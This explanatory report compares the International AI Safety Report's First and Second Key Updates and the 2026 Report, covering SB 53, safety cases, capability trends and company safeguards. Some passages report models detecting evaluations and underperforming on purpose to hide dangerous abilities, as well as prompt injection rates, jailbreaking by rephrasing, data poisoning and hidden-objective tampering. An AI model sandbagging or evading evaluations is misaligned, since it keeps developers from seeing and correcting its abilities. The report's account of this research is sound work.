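SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the website TensorFeed. The German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* explains that large developers must publish and follow a safety framework. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state and give whistleblowers an anonymous channel. Fines can reach $1 million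 per violation. New York has passed a nearly identical law, the RAISE Act.

For these companies, having a framework is no longer voluntary. In response, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to explain how its practices align with SB 53 and the EU code. It kept its older Preparedness Framework as the basis for managing the most serious risks. The California law leaves much of a framework's content to the company, however, so it does more to hold developers to their commitments than to ensure those commitments are adequate. The law's future is also uncertain, because a presidential order from December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. Many legal experts expect the order itself to face challenges in court.

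### Safety cases and evidence of results

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system will stay within stated limits. Aviation and nuclear engineers have used safety cases for years. Bengio and colleagues found that several leading AI developers mentioned safety cases in their frameworks but that few companies used them. They also found that experts disagreed about whether safety cases suit general-purpose AI.

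OpenAI has since gone further. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those in aviation would be difficult. By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before release.

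The September guidelines require someone outside the team that wrote a safety case to write a dissenting report that looks for flaws in it, and the team must respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and each can veto the training run. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, training stops automatically if nobody responds to a priority safety alert in time. OpenAI was still putting these rules into practice when it published them. A dissenting report should help counter wishful thinking, but the leaders with a veto work for a company that wants to release its models.

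Evidence that such procedures reduce harm is still limited. The Update cites an OECD analysis of 20 organisations that took part in the G7 and OECD reporting framework. Most combined measurements with expert judgement, but few published their full methods or systematically checked whether their controls improved real-world results.

That framework is now moving towards a second version. OpenAI's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* describes how more than 100 outside testers, who spoke 45 languages between them, looked for problems in its model GPT-4o before launch. This was a serious effort, but judging its results would require data on how much harm the model caused after launch and how much the testing prevented.

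## How does it differ from the First Key Update of October 2025?

The First Key Update covers what AI systems can do and what risks follow, while the Second Key Update, published six weeks later, covers what people are doing to manage those risks.

| | First Key Update | Second Key Update |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 15 October 2025 | 25 November 2025 |
| Title | *Capabilities and Risk Implications* | *Technical Safeguards and Risk Management* |
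| Question | What can AI systems do, and what risks follow? | What are developers, researchers and governments doing about the risks? |
| Structure | Capabilities, then implications for risks | Technical methods, then institutional approaches |
| Writing group | 16 people | 11 people |

### The two writing groups

Bengio, Clare and Prunkl had the same roles in both Updates, which also had the same 23 senior advisers. Nine members of the writing group worked on both: Andriushchenko, Bucknall, Fox, Maslej, McGlynn, Mindermann, Murray, Privitera and Rismani. Casper and Newman joined for the Second Update. *International AI Safety Report First Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) lists seven writers who do not appear in the Second.

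| Writer | Affiliation | Field |
|---|---|---|
| Tiancheng Hu | University of Cambridge | Language models and social behaviour |
| Cameron Jones | Stony Brook University | Persuasion and deception by AI |
| Sam Manning | Centre for the Governance of AI | AI and jobs |
| Vasilios Mavroudis | The Alan Turing Institute | Cybersecurity |
| Charlotte Stix | Apollo Research | AI governance, loss of control |
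| Lucia Velasco | Maastricht University | AI policy, economics |
| Nicole Wheeler | Advanced Research and Invention Agency | Biosecurity |

The change of subject probably explains most of this turnover, although the team has given no known public reason. Wheeler, Mavroudis, Manning and Stix work on biological risk, cyberattacks, jobs and the control of AI systems, which have sections in the First Update but not in the Second. The Second Update's two newcomers specialise in safeguards and risk-management standards.

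The 2026 Report supports this reading. It covers both subjects, and Bengio and colleagues list all seven missing writers in its writing group, so they had not left the project for good. Seven of the nine people who stayed became chapter leads or core writers of that report, and the other two had advised the Chair on planning it. It looks as though a permanent core team brought in specialists as the subject required. This explains the absence of Velasco and Stix less well, because their knowledge of policy would have suited the Second Update too. Some people may just have been busy.

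### What the First Update found

The First Update's main finding was that AI had improved quickly in 2025, and that much of the improvement came from new methods rather than larger models. Developers used reinforcement learning to reward models for solving problems correctly. They also let models use more computing power to work through a problem before answering.

In July 2025, several general-purpose models achieved a gold-medal score on the International Mathematical Olympiad by solving five of its six problems under competition-like conditions. Bengio and colleagues warned that such problems have clear answers and established methods, unlike much real mathematical work.

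The best models solved over 60% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, up from about 40% in late 2024 and almost none at the start of that year. Models may have solved some of these problems from memory, because one analysis found that up to 35% of their output matched the benchmark word for word.

The longest software tasks that the best systems could complete half the time, called the 50% time horizon, grew from 18 minutes of human work to over two hours in a year. This implies a doubling roughly every four and a half months. Leading models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

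Results on realistic office work were much weaker. The best AI agents available before October 2025 completed fewer than 40% of tasks in a customer service simulation, 30% of 175 tasks in a simulated software firm and 12% of open-ended web tasks such as planning a trip.

Many people had started using AI at work, but overall employment and wages had changed little. One study did suggest that young workers in AI-intensive roles were faring worse.

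Bengio and colleagues also described a few studies in which models recognised that they were being tested and changed their behaviour. A model might, for example, do worse on purpose, which would hide a dangerous ability from its developer. Nearly all the evidence came from laboratories, so it was uncertain how far the findings applied to models in real use.

### The precaution that links the two Updates

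In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released a model with extra protections against its use for weapons, although none had proof that its model was dangerous. The First Update describes what each company did, and the Second Update starts from there.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 of its framework. This level requires stronger security against theft of the model and restrictions aimed at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company's tests had not shown that the model crossed the Level 3 threshold, but it could not rule out that further tests would. OpenAI made a similar decision about GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. It had no definitive evidence that they could help a novice make a biological weapon, but it could not rule this out, so it applied the safeguards it reserves for "High capability" models.

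Google DeepMind released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think with additional protections for a slightly different reason. It found that the model's knowledge of these weapons was enough to count as an early warning sign.

These companies acted because they could not show that a model was safe enough. Acting on that basis requires less evidence than showing that the model was dangerous, which matters because direct evidence is hard to get. The clearest test would be an uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with and without an AI model. In the 2026 Report, Bengio and colleagues explain that such a study of actual weapons work could break national security laws or international treaties, so researchers often use harmless substitutes, such as growing low-risk bacteria.

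The indirect evidence is open to dispute. The First Update cites a study in which language models outperformed 94% of the experts tested at troubleshooting virology lab procedures. This is worrying, but a person who gets good advice still needs materials, equipment and practical skill.

Bengio and colleagues cite the First Update for this episode in the introduction to the Second, and mention tighter security, controls on how people could use the models, and real-time monitoring. The rest of the Second Update reviews how well safeguards work in general but gives no figures for how well these three companies' protections stop someone who wants to build a weapon.

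The Second Update also simplifies the account by grouping Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind together as unable to rule out that their models could help create biological weapons. This describes Anthropic and OpenAI better than Google DeepMind. The 2026 Report restores the distinction by describing each company separately.

### What became of both Updates in the 2026 Report

The 2026 Report covers the First Update's subjects in its first two chapters, on capabilities and on risks, and the Second Update's subjects in Chapter 3, on risk management.

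Chapter 3 also has a section on societal resilience, a topic the Second Update had left for this edition. Bengio and colleagues sort resilience measures by what they do before, during and after a shock. Against cyberattacks, for instance, multi-factor authentication makes a break-in less likely, and isolating infected systems keeps essential services running. Offline backups help an organisation recover without paying a ransom, and reporting the incident helps others prepare for the next one. Bengio and colleagues caution that there is little evidence of how well most of these measures work against harm from AI.

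The First Update gives a time horizon of over two hours, but the 2026 Report's list of key developments says that AI agents can reliably complete some programming tasks of about half an hour. The second figure is lower because it requires success 80% of the time instead of 50%, not because AI had got worse. The 2026 Report gives both figures further on. The stricter measure is more useful to someone deciding whether to rely on an AI agent, since few employers would accept work that fails half the time.

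The 2026 Report also projects that, by this stricter measure, AI systems could complete tasks lasting several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030 if the trend of doubling every seven months continues.

The passages on risk mostly became firmer as evidence accumulated:

- **Tests:** The First Update said that some models may be able to detect an evaluation. The 2026 Report says that models now regularly do so.
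- **Jobs:** The 2026 Report cites studies from Denmark and the United States that found no effect on overall employment. It also has more evidence of falling employment among young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI.
- **Cyberattacks:** The First Update stressed that AI still needed human guidance to carry out a full attack. The 2026 Report keeps this point but adds a case from November 2025, in which an AI developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the work of an intrusion.

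The 2026 Report describes one result less accurately than the First Update does. The First Update reports that an AI system in a US government competition found 77% of the "synthetic" vulnerabilities, meaning flaws that the organisers had planted in software. The executive summary of the 2026 Report says the system found 77% of the vulnerabilities "present in real software". Nobody could calculate that figure, because nobody knows how many flaws real software contains. The section on cyberattacks makes the same mistake in its opening summary but describes the result correctly further on.

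The Second Update's material changed less, partly because it was only ten weeks old. The 2026 Report keeps the chart of prompt injection attacks and extends it to slightly newer models. According to the caption, the success rate within ten attempts has been falling but "remains relatively high", whereas the Second Update put it at about half in its text. In its executive summary, the 2026 Report also drops the Second Update's broader claim that skilled attackers can get past safeguards in general about half the time. It makes a claim closer to the evidence, that users can "sometimes" get harmful answers by rephrasing a request or splitting it into steps.

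The finding about 250 poisoned documents does not appear in the 2026 Report's section on safeguards or in its box on attacks against AI systems. The box still discusses poisoning and gives more space to tampering, in which someone interferes with a model's development to give it a hidden objective. Nothing suggests that the authors had lost confidence in the finding, and they may have left it out to save space.

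Other edits are small. The Second Update's caption for the Swiss cheese diagram says that current techniques for managing AI risk "are all flawed", while the 2026 Report's caption says they "have flaws". The Second Update also says that at least 12 companies had a safety framework, while the 2026 Report says that 12 companies "published or updated" one during 2025.

The 2026 Report also fills the Second Update's most obvious gap by discussing California's SB 53 by name. It presents the law, alongside the EU's AI Act and South Korea's law, as an early case of a government turning voluntary practices into legal duties. Bengio and colleagues judged that it was too early to tell what effect SB 53 or the other new rules would have.
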